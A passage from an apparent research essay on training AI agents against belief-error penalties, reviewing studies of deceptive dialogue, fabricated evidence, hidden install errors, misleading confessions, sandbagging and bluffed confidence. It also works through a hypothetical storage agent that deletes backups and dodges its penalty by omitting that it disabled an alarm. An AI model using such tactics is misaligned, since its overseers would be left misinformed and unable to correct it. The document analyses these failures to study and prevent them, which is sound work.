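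In the researchers' main task, House Showing, the speaker plays a seller who wants a buyer to come to a viewing. The seller knows five facts: the house is small, it has a garage, it has a basement, it has no backyard, and the neighbourhood is noisy. Another model plays the buyer, who wants only some of these features and decides at the end whether to come. In each of up to ten turns, the seller can tell the truth about each feature, lie about it or leave it out, which gives $3^5=243$ options per turn. They made sure that the house never fully suited the buyer, so the seller usually had something to gain by misleading the buyer.

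They used three other tasks for measurement but not for training. In these, a nutritionist advises a tired patient, a charity worker asks someone to give up part of a $2 bonus, and two negotiators divide books, hats and a ball that they value differently. The underlying theory assumes a naive listener, which is convenient but leaves out the suspicion that makes real observers hard to model.

### The belief misalignment score

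To find out what the buyer believed, the researchers had a language model read the conversation and guess. Let $\phi$ be the list of true answers, with 1 for a feature the house has and 0 for one it lacks. Let $b_t$ be the buyer's beliefs after the seller's $t$-th utterance, and $n$ the number of utterances. Belief misalignment is

$$M=\frac{\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1}{n}$$

The bars mean the gap between belief and truth, added up over all the features. $M$ is positive if the buyer's beliefs were further from the truth after the conversation than before it, and negative if they were closer.

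The training counts only the buyer's first and last beliefs. A seller who convinces the buyer at turn two that the street is quiet, and admits at turn nine that it isn't, is not penalised for the buyer's false belief in between. That is harmless here because the buyer decides at the end. But the storage supervisor approves deletions during the week, so a correction on Friday would come too late for her.

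Scoring the listener's beliefs catches misleading answers that counting lies would miss. In an example from the paper's appendix, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, and the sales agent replies that the display is responsive and feels intuitive. The agent never says anything plainly false, so the count of deceptive statements is zero, but the customer ends up wrong about three out of five features.

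The researchers compared their score with four others, all of which also rely on a language model's judgement. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a five-point scale of deceptiveness:

| Measure | What the judging model estimates | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Whether the speaker intends each utterance to deceive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | How deceptive each utterance is, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
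| Falsehood count | Whether the speaker gives deliberately false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | The listener's distance from the truth, with a strong influence from their starting beliefs | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | The change in the listener's distance from the truth | 0.788 |

Both measures based on beliefs beat all three based on statements, but it is less certain which of the two is better. With 60 dialogues, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.788 runs from 0.67 to 0.87, so belief misalignment may be no better than deceptive regret. The ratings show only that people call a conversation deceptive when the score is high. The raters weren't the listeners, and nobody measured what the raters themselves would have believed about the house.

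### What the training changed

Instruction tuning had made some of the models worse at House Showing, where higher scores are worse. The tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 0.49, compared with 0.37 for the untuned version. The gap was much larger for the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.67 with tuning and 0.20 without. In the nutrition task, where the truth helps the speaker more, tuning improved the smaller model's score from 0.44 to 0.13. Asking the models to be honest was also unreliable, improving GPT-4o-mini's score on House Showing but worsening the larger Llama model's.

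Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller model on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues and tested it on 2,400 others. The model first learned to imitate existing conversations. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it was rewarded only at the end of each conversation, so an early evasive remark could count against the seller if it left the buyer mistaken at the end. They tried three methods: KTO, which learns from examples marked good or bad; REINFORCE, an old and simple method; and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves at each update.

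| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, misalignment only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

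In the main result, PPO reduced belief misalignment from 0.49 to 0.11, or by 77.6 per cent. Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice, which is hard to agree with. But training for honesty may not have caused the seller's loss of reward. The KTO run trained only for task reward also ended at 0.40, so something about this stage of training seems to have hurt performance whatever the goal. Imitating filtered dialogues, presumably the less deceptive ones, halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward.

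Judging by its label, the PPO run left out the task reward, which corresponds to a very large $\lambda$ in the formula for the understanding penalty. The only run that combined the two goals used KTO, and it did about as well as the KTO run trained on misalignment alone. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the trade-off a developer would face when choosing $\lambda$.

The scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.49 therefore doesn't mean that buyers were wrong about half the features. Raw scores on the house task mostly lay between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score 0.67, and even the untrained seller would have left buyers slightly better informed on average. PPO's average was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.21.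 Since no score can fall below zero, a minority of buyers must have fared much worse than average.

The model learned from a reward computed on its listener's beliefs, and the improvement carried over to conversations it hadn't trained on. It is not known whether a person would have come away better informed. The same measure served as the training reward and the test, and a language model supplied the beliefs in both. The paper and its appendices report no human evaluation after training. *Deception in Dialogue*, the version listed for the 2026 ICLR conference, gives the same main figures.

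This matters because the estimated beliefs are sometimes odd. In one appendix example, an honest seller says that the house is big, has no garage and is in a quiet area. The buyer's recorded belief that the house has a backyard then changes from true to false, though the seller hasn't mentioned one. After the next message, the buyer apparently stops believing that the area is quiet, just after saying that they would rather it weren't. Perhaps the judging model recorded what the buyer wanted as what the buyer believed. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that a listener who misreads the speaker would distort the score. Their example suggests that their rational listener doesn't avoid this problem, although they say it does.

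They also kept the features independent of each other. In a real sale, a truthful remark about the number of bathrooms may lead a buyer to expect more bedrooms than there are. If a small house has many bedrooms, a seller who lies that it is big may make the buyer's estimate of the bedrooms more accurate. A penalty based only on beliefs about bedrooms would favour that lie.

### Causing a false belief and leaving one alone

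The formula can also give a good score to a seller who has badly misled someone. Take three features: there is a garage, the street isn't quiet, and there is a basement, so $\phi=(1,0,1)$. The buyer starts with no idea, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The seller mentions the garage, then calls the street peaceful, and the buyer's beliefs move to (0.9, 0.8, 0.5):

$$M=\frac{(0.1+0.8+0.5)-(0.5+0.5+0.5)}{2}=\frac{1.4-1.5}{2}=-0.05$$

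The score is negative, which looks like an improvement, because the buyer gained more accuracy about the garage than they lost about the street. But if they are a light sleeper, they are much worse off than before. The logarithmic penalty would have shown the problem, since its total over the three features rises from 2.08 to 2.41. Giving more weight to the features the buyer cares about would also help.

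Now suppose the buyer arrives 95 per cent sure that the street is quiet, and the seller never mentions the traffic. The buyer's belief doesn't change, so $M=0$. The seller gets the same score as one whose buyer knew about the traffic all along.

This happens in the paper's own example of deception by omission. A charity worker doesn't mention that the charity has no full-time team and hasn't yet helped 100 children. The donor ends up wrong on both points, and Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the conversation's score of 0.25 to the omissions. But according to the recorded beliefs, the donor held both mistaken beliefs before the worker said anything, so they add nothing to the score. The whole score comes from two other changes. The donor came to think, wrongly, that the charity was new and had high running costs, and stopped believing that it planned a kitchen in Kenya, which the worker had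 talked about in almost every message.

The cause is the choice of baseline, the situation against which the listener's error is measured. Abdulhai and colleagues' formula uses the listener's prior beliefs. Other options are what the listener would have believed had the system done nothing (a baseline that Max Harms's work on corrigibility also uses) and the full truth, which amounts to scoring the final error as it stands. Abdulhai and colleagues seem to use the full truth in places. Their project page describes belief misalignment as the listener's distance from the truth over all time-steps, and the laptop conversation scores 0.6, which is three wrong features out of five. With seven messages from the agent, the formula could have given at most 3/7, or 0.43, before rescaling.

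In the storage case, suppose the question is whether the agent is deleting backups. It is, and the supervisor's error is the probability she gives to "no":

| What happens | Error before | Error if the agent had sent no message | Error after | Score against prior belief | Score against inaction | Score against full truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report misleads her | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
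| She is already wrong, and the agent says nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A colleague warns her, and the agent talks her out of it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A salesman misleads her, and the agent says nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The agent tells her everything, and she skims it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

If the baseline is the supervisor's prior belief, the agent is held responsible for any change in that belief while it is operating, including changes caused by the salesman, but not for suppressing the colleague's warning. If the baseline is inaction, the agent is held responsible only for its own influence. If the baseline is the full truth, it is held responsible for every mistaken belief the supervisor has about the listed questions, including those that result from the supervisor's own inattention.

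Inaction is an awkward baseline for beliefs about the agent itself, though it may sound the fairest. If the agent had really done nothing, it wouldn't have deleted any backups, and the supervisor would have been right. The agent has to be compared with one that made the same deletions and kept quiet. Developers can do this with a simulated listener by running it twice, once with the messages and once without, but they can't do it with a real supervisor.

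In training, the choice matters less than the table suggests. The supervisor's prior error is fixed before the agent says anything, so subtracting it lowers the score of every possible conversation by the same amount. Suppose she starts at 0.9 and a frank message would bring her to 0. Measured against her prior belief, silence scores 0 and frankness −0.9. Measured against the full truth, they score 0.9 and 0. Frankness wins by 0.9 either way, and the same goes for inaction as long as developers work out that baseline from the start of the conversation. The PPO seller therefore did have a reason to correct its buyers' mistakes, even though silence scored zero. (Dividing by $n$ spoils this slightly. A seller who has told one lie can cut its score to a fifth by stretching the conversation from two utterances to ten.)

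The baseline matters if developers penalise only increases in error and treat every decrease as zero. They might well do this if they thought an agent should be responsible only for mistakes it causes. Silence and frankness would then both score zero, and even a slight disadvantage to frankness would lead the agent to stay silent. The baseline also matters when developers use the score as a test. If the score is measured against people's prior beliefs, an agent that averages zero may look perfectly honest even though everyone it dealt with is as mistaken as before.

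For an understanding penalty, full truth on a short list of questions looks like the best choice. The storage agent didn't cause its supervisor's mistake, so a rule that covered only the beliefs an agent causes wouldn't penalise it, even though the penalty is meant for this kind of case. The list should still allow justified silences, for instance when the fact is somebody else's secret.

### Rewarding a reader's forecasts

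An earlier experiment used the full-truth baseline and then tested the result on people. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, wanted a model to express its uncertainty so that readers would know how far to trust it. Their model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, writes a paragraph on a topic. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to answer a related trivia question, giving a probability to each possible answer, and the reward is

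$$r=\ln f(y\mid x,z)$$

where $f(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability the reader gives to the correct answer $y$ to question $x$ after reading text $z$. This is the logarithmic penalty with its sign reversed.

The logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting exactly the probabilities they believe. The distance in Abdulhai and colleagues' formula lacks this property. Suppose the storage agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a second copy of a file exists. If it passes on that figure and the supervisor believes it, her expected distance from the truth is 0.48. If it persuades her that the copy certainly exists, her expected distance is only 0.40. The distance therefore rewards the agent for overstating what it knows, while the logarithm penalises false certainty extremely heavily. This flaw in the distance did no harm in House Showing,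 because the seller knew all the facts.

The model first learned to imitate summaries of its own repeated attempts, which stated each answer with confidence that matched how often the attempts gave it. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on the reader's forecasts. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained only to be correct, and its readers' confidence matched their accuracy much better. This held for both human and simulated readers, and with simulated readers it carried over to science questions, biomedical questions and short biographies.

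So a reward computed on a simulated reader can make real people's beliefs more accurate, a possibility that Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment leaves open. But the conditions were favourable. The readers had instructions to ignore anything they already knew, so they brought no mistaken beliefs with them, and the model had no incentive to mislead them. It is also much easier to simulate a reader picking an answer out of a paragraph than one working out from a report what an AI agent would do next month.

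### Rewarding the change in belief instead

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, ran nearly the opposite experiment, rewarding a model for moving a listener's belief in a chosen direction, whether or not that moved it closer to the truth. The model played the prosecutor in real criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, and another model played a juror. The prosecutor had three turns and a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was essentially the rise in the juror's probability of convicting.

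Training made the prosecutors far more persuasive. Against a juror who began at 10 per cent, one model raised that probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after, and a larger model by 0.37 before and 0.86 after. The prosecutors also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. The models invented more on tasks they hadn't trained on too, including Abdulhai and colleagues' house and nutrition conversations, where the larger model's inventions more than doubled.

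Some of this may not have been deception in the usual sense. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that claims they had invented weren't in the evidence, and they did worst when questioned in the middle of the trial. A penalty on belief error would apply whether or not the model recognised that it had invented a claim.

Wei and colleagues also tried a penalty, but applied it to tactics rather than beliefs. A judging model looked for 11 kinds of misconduct, such as false information, misrepresentation and threats, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 for each kind it used. This cut the number of kinds used by more than half, but it also held back persuasion, which improved by only about a quarter. Most of the reduction was in coercion, and distortion proved harder to remove. Because distortion is what produces false beliefs, this is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent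 them by penalising tactics. The same model acted as juror, as judge for the penalty and as auditor of the results, so this experiment too lacked an independent check.

Two simpler remedies did little under the original reward. Instructions that listed the forbidden tactics helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued, and the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications but barely changed their behaviour, so the main obstacle was evidently their incentives rather than a lack of knowledge.

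### Beliefs about the speaker

None of these rewards depends on what the listener believes about the speaker's aims. In House Showing it would be easy to add a sixth entry to $\phi$, such as "the seller wants a visit whether or not the house suits you". The researchers gave the seller its instructions, so they would know the intended answer. Abdulhai and colleagues come nearest to such a reward in an invented negotiation over a shared river. One country cares most about irrigation but pretends to care about hydropower, so the other gives way on irrigation. The conversation scores 0.72 for belief misalignment but only 0.2 for falsehoods. The mistaken belief here is about what the speaker wants, but the example was a demonstration of the measure, and no model trained on it.

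Outside such games, somebody has to find the right answer. Smith and colleagues point out that when a model only talks, its utterances are its only actions, so if it contradicts itself there may be no other evidence of which statement it believes. It helps to use a setting where the model acts as well as talks. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents in a game about shared resources announce what they would do on their next turn, and compared the announcements with what they did. The paper counted 44 per cent of the announcements as lies when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when they had permission. The method is simple and needs no theory of what a model wants. But it would also count an agent as lying if the agent honestly announced a plan and then changed its mind, and it doesn't show whether any other player believed the announcement.

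*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses this kind of check as a training reward. The researchers added a new role, the observer, to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares weights with the model's ordinary assistant role and answers questions about what the assistant has done or will do. For example, it might predict how the assistant's reply would change if somebody edited the prompt. The researchers find the right answer by running the assistant on the edited prompt several times. They reward the observer for giving a probability close to the measured frequency, so they don't have to settle the assistant's true aim first.

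They tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour that its training hadn't covered, such as flattery, cheating on coding tasks and claiming to have run code that never ran. The results use a measure called AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random bad case than to a random good one, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
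| A separate model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model that translates the assistant's activations into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models that were trained on the same questions but didn't share the assistant's weights scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This is fairly strong evidence that the observer uses information unavailable to models without those weights. The cheating test had only 40 cases, so its result is less reliable than the overall average, which includes it. The training also made the assistant easier to monitor with the other methods.

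The observer's reward depends on whether its answer is right, not on what a person makes of it. The same is true of OpenAI's confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessions work because an honest admission is usually easier to produce and check than a convincing lie. In one experiment, they deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it on the main task by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge marked the confessions, yet they became more accurate throughout training and ended close to 100 per cent accuracy.

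Unlike an understanding penalty, a reward for confessing would give the storage agent no reason to prefer removing duplicates to deleting the backups. The two rewards are separate, so the agent would still get its 100 for deleting the backups, plus an extra reward for confessing. The honest persona that Dietz and colleagues trained can't affect the model's main task. With either method, the supervisor still has to read the report and act on it.

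Barak and colleagues tested models that had reason to do badly on purpose, because a score above 50 per cent would stop the developers from deploying them. On this test, confessions seemed to get worse with training. When the researchers read the failures, they found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid crossing the threshold. Someone reading such a confession would understand the model's method but could still be wrong about its aim.

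## How a system can lower the penalty without informing anyone

Developers can train a system only on the belief error they can measure, $\hat E$, which is a proxy for how wrong the supervisor really is, $E$. The proxy can track $E$ closely until training starts to optimise $\hat E$. Training then reinforces whatever lowers $\hat E$ most easily, and that is often something other than informing people.

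The storage agent could lower its penalty in several other ways. If developers ask the supervisor the same ten questions every week, the agent's report can cover those ten and omit that it switched off the deletion alarm. If a language model stands in for her, the agent can write in terms that the model can interpret but she can't. The agent can even lower her real error without telling her anything. Suppose she wrongly believes that the agent never checks for a second copy before deleting a file. If it stops checking, her belief becomes true and the penalty disappears.

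### Raising the weight

The obvious response to a weak measure is to raise $\lambda$. Suppose a misleading act gains the agent 10 units of reward and causes a belief error of 0.8. If the measure captured all of that error, any $\lambda$ above $10/0.8 = 12.5$ would deter the act. If it captures an error of only 0.2, $\lambda$ must be above $10/0.2 = 50$.

But the larger weight applies to everything else the agent does. Suppose it could also repack old files in a way that is useful but hard to explain, and that this leaves the supervisor with an error of 0.3. The measure detects all of this error because the agent has not disguised her confusion. The penalty for repacking is 3.75 at $\lambda=12.5$ and 15 at $\lambda=50$. If repacking is worth 10 to the company, the agent would do it under the accurate measure but not under the weak one.

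| Measured error of the misleading act | $\lambda$ must exceed | Penalty on the useful act at that $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 30 |
| 0 | No weight is enough | – |

The agent can also move down this table during training. A higher $\lambda$ gives it more reason to find a version of the misleading act with a measured error of 0.1. If developers respond by doubling $\lambda$ again, they will mostly punish honest but complicated acts. So the fraction of the error that the measure captures matters much more than the size of $\lambda$.

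### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people giving feedback see only some of the agent's behaviour. That method has no understanding penalty, but a limited view causes the same problem for any score that depends on what people believe.

In their model, an evaluator compares two runs of an agent. She sees an observation of each run, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and usually prefers the run that she believes went better. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns to value a run at $G_{\text{obs}}$, the value she would expect from what she saw, instead of its real value $G$. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

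$$E^+=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G)\qquad E^-=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is how much she overestimates the run, and $E^-$ is how much she underestimates it. At least one of them is always zero, so $G_{\text{obs}}=G+E^+-E^-$. Averaging over all the runs that a policy produces gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

where $J$ is the policy's real value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its apparent value. An agent can therefore look better by doing better work, by making the evaluator overestimate it more, or by making her underestimate it less.

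Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the policy that is actually best. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower but it is actually worse, meaning that the agent has corrected the evaluator's low opinion at the expense of the task.

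They prove that, when the same events always produce the same observation, the trained policy must show at least one of these failures if it isn't really the best policy and the best policy isn't one that training would pick. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the best policy, so by the equation above its $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$ must be higher. Either $\bar E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

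Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, gave more everyday examples in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan. A child who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play may sweep the dirt under the sofa, which is deceptive inflation. Or he may carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working. This is overjustification, because the detour slows the cleaning and disturbs his parents, who are trying to watch television.

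### The terminal log

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software for a user. It first installs the drivers for a graphics chip, then decides whether to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the chip. The drivers are worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can try the installation normally, which logs any error, or add a short instruction that discards error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts a further $r$.

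The evaluator sees only the log. If it shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped there or it tried, failed and hid the error. Let $p_H$ be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. A log with a visible failure looks worth $1-5=-4$, and a log that doesn't mention CUDA looks worth $1-p_H(5+r)$. If the installation is worth attempting, training teaches the agent to hide errors whenever the silent log looks better:

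$$1-p_H(5+r)>-4\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r=1$, the threshold is 5/6, so the agent has no reason to stop hiding failures unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. If she hated hidden failures enough to set $r=5$, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

The table shows two of the cases that Lang and colleagues tested, both with $r=1$. In the "good odds" case, the installation works half the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 50 per cent. In the "poor odds" case, it works one time in ten and her suspicion is 90 per cent.

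| After installing the drivers, the agent | Good odds: real value | Good odds: apparent value | Poor odds: real value | Poor odds: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation is likely to succeed, the agent should try it and log any error, but it learns to hide errors because that looks better to the evaluator. When the installation will probably fail, the agent should stop. But stopping looks very bad to an evaluator who suspects hidden errors, so the agent learns to try anyway, because a visible failure proves that it isn't hiding one.

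Making the evaluator more suspicious can't fix the case where the installation works less than a third of the time. Stopping is actually best then, but a hidden attempt always looks better, because it leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better one if it succeeds. The agent therefore hides its errors when the evaluator is trusting and makes pointless attempts in full view when the evaluator is suspicious.

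A companion example involves a hidden success instead of a hidden failure. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no trace. A "verbose" setting records everything, but the user finds the long output annoying. If NumPy installs successfully half the time and the annoyance lowers the payoff by 1, the normal installation is worth 3 on average, the verbose one is worth 2.5, and stopping after Python is worth 1. Yet the agent never learns to choose the normal installation. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that an empty log means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for a possible success. Below 30 per cent, it learns to use the verbose setting.

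In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the trained agents switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. The examples are tiny and the researchers built them to isolate these failures, so they don't show how common the failures are in real training.

### Paying to look clear

An understanding penalty can cause overjustification even when the measurement is perfect. Suppose that, in the case with poor odds, the developers know the real value of every run and the exact size of the evaluator's error, and they subtract $\lambda$ times that error from the real value. Stopping then scores $1-5.4\lambda$, because she underestimates its value by 5.4. The open attempt scores −2.5, with no penalty, because she sees exactly what happened. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.65, the agent scores higher by attempting the installation, though it would have stopped without the penalty.

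A one-line message saying why the storage agent stopped would take far less effort, but it would help only if the evaluator believed it. The agents in maze experiments had the same difficulty, since they could communicate only by moving. A storage agent can write, but its supervisor has limited time. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work. The adviser is better informed but supervises the student less well, because they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

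Filan compared this with costly signalling in economics, where someone gives something up to prove a quality they really have. Emmons pointed out that here the person receiving the signal bears the loss, because the agent's reward is simply her good opinion. Filan also thought developers might welcome overjustification if they are worried about what their system is doing and want to design a better one. That seems right for testing, when information about the agent may be worth more than the task. It is less convincing for an agent that files a forty-page report on duplicates every Friday, because the reader may miss a mention of deleted backups deep in the report.

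Both definitions depend on the policy chosen for comparison, and Emmons told Filan that the researchers had considered others. An agent that stands still leaves people less informed than one that reads them the phone book, but few would call it deceptive. Comparing with the best policy, and counting only errors about how well the task went, avoids labelling it deceptive. But Filan noted that if the ideal agent happened to explain a great deal in passing, an ordinary agent that explained less could count as deceptive. The definitions also miss errors about the agent's aims. If the storage supervisor correctly judges how well this week went but wrongly thinks the agent would never delete an only copy, both her overestimation and her underestimation are zero.

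### What training on approval has taught models

In a 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. They also showed that a proxy can look accurate before training makes it unreliable. For programming tasks, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests available. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, only slightly lower than the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

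After the model was trained on the flawed reward, people mistook its wrong programs for correct ones 47.9 per cent of the time, up from 29.6 per cent. This happened even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests of their own. The programs had become harder to read, so people depended more on those tests, and wrong programs could pass them even though the tests had played no part in training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the increase.

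A probe of the model's internals did little better than guessing, though the same probe had identified a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector tested on planted deception will find deception that training produces by accident.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in other kinds of misleading language. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A penalty on belief error would catch the paltering only if the developers asked about the right belief.

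An agent can also misrepresent its own abilities. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this with a model of delegation. A user can do a task herself, which is reliable but takes effort, or pay an agent a smaller fee to try it. The agent reports high or low confidence and keeps the fee whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

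The researchers prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user trusted every report, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a confident report. An agent could then report high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without damaging its reputation. An agent may sometimes even gain by reporting low confidence on an easy task, partly because the user learns nothing about an agent she turns down.

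They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't be mistaken about its chances. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail, and on 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. Where the theory predicted that it would always bluff, it bluffed 72 per cent of the time. This seems to be mainly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. It estimated a 68 per cent chance that she would delegate after a confident report, when in fact she always would. A model that predicted its user's behaviour better would probably have bluffed more.

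The distortion persisted when the model had to judge its own chances on real mathematics questions:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The middle row matters most to a user, because she needs the report to tell good answers from bad ones. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could recover only 29 per cent of that loss. She could not recover the rest because the agent gives the same report for tasks it will probably complete and many that it won't, so she can't tell them apart however sceptical she is.

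These experiments used a formula as the user, and the model played a game for fees, so the figures don't predict how often a deployed agent would bluff. The user also had no way to penalise a bad report except by going elsewhere. Developers have more power during training, because they can run the tasks that a user would have turned down and score every report against the result. The study measured the pressure that an understanding penalty would have to overcome, but did not test whether such a penalty could overcome it.

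### Modelling what the evaluator believes

One remedy is to stop treating the evaluator as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples, using a learning method that was given what the artificial evaluator would believe after each log. Standard training got all four wrong, and the corrected method got three right. The researchers attributed one of those three to luck, because the feedback fit more than one answer.

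The failure occurred in the CUDA case when the installation was likely to succeed. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so a learner can infer from the evaluator's choices only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. It can fit those choices perfectly while concluding that success is much more valuable when the agent suppresses errors than when it doesn't. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what she values.

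*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the idea to evaluators who see everything but don't understand it all. It cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it. On video this looked like a grasp, so people approved. Developers who knew what those people believed could treat their approval as a preference for grasping.

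People can't hold a probability for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré assume that they think in terms of features. Let $\phi_i$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $b_i$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and $w_i$ how much she values it:

$$\text{feedback}=\sum_i b_i w_i\qquad\text{real value}=\sum_i \phi_i w_i$$

Developers who know $b$ can work out $w$ from her feedback on enough examples, and then use $\phi$ to calculate the real value of anything the agent does.

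One example concerns code with four relevant features: security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the program is valid. The evaluator reviews four programs, one of which has a security hole that she doesn't notice. Since she never believes that a hole is present, her feedback doesn't show how much she minds them, and a learner could even conclude that she likes them. Suppose she also reviews a fifth program, spots a hole in it and gives it −3, but gives 1 to a program that she believes differs only in having no hole. A security hole must then be worth −4 to her. If the program she scored 1 is the one with the unnoticed hole, its real value is also −3, so the method has corrected a mistake that she still doesn't know she made.

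Roughly, then, the evaluator has to notice each kind of problem at least once, in examples varied enough to separate its effect from everything else, but she doesn't have to catch every problem. This is much less demanding than perfect oversight, but it may still be too demanding for the errors that matter most. For example, if no supervisor has realised that a storage agent would delete the only copy of a file, no feedback will show how much supervisors mind.

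Developers would also need to know $b$, and nobody has a list of the features that a person uses. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the true one if it can express the same beliefs and values. They suggest building it from a large language model's internal representations. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, developers might prompt the language model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tune it to do so, or use an earlier and less capable version. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally, and models that imitate less knowledgeable people tend to show more knowledge than those people have.

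Even if the method worked, it would give the agent a better objective while leaving the evaluator as mistaken as before. For an understanding penalty, its main use would be to improve $\hat E$, and an agent trained against that estimate would still benefit from any remaining errors. Extending the penalty to the model's visible reasoning is not a safe way to make up for a poor estimate, because penalising that reasoning can make it less informative.

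### Scoring whole policies

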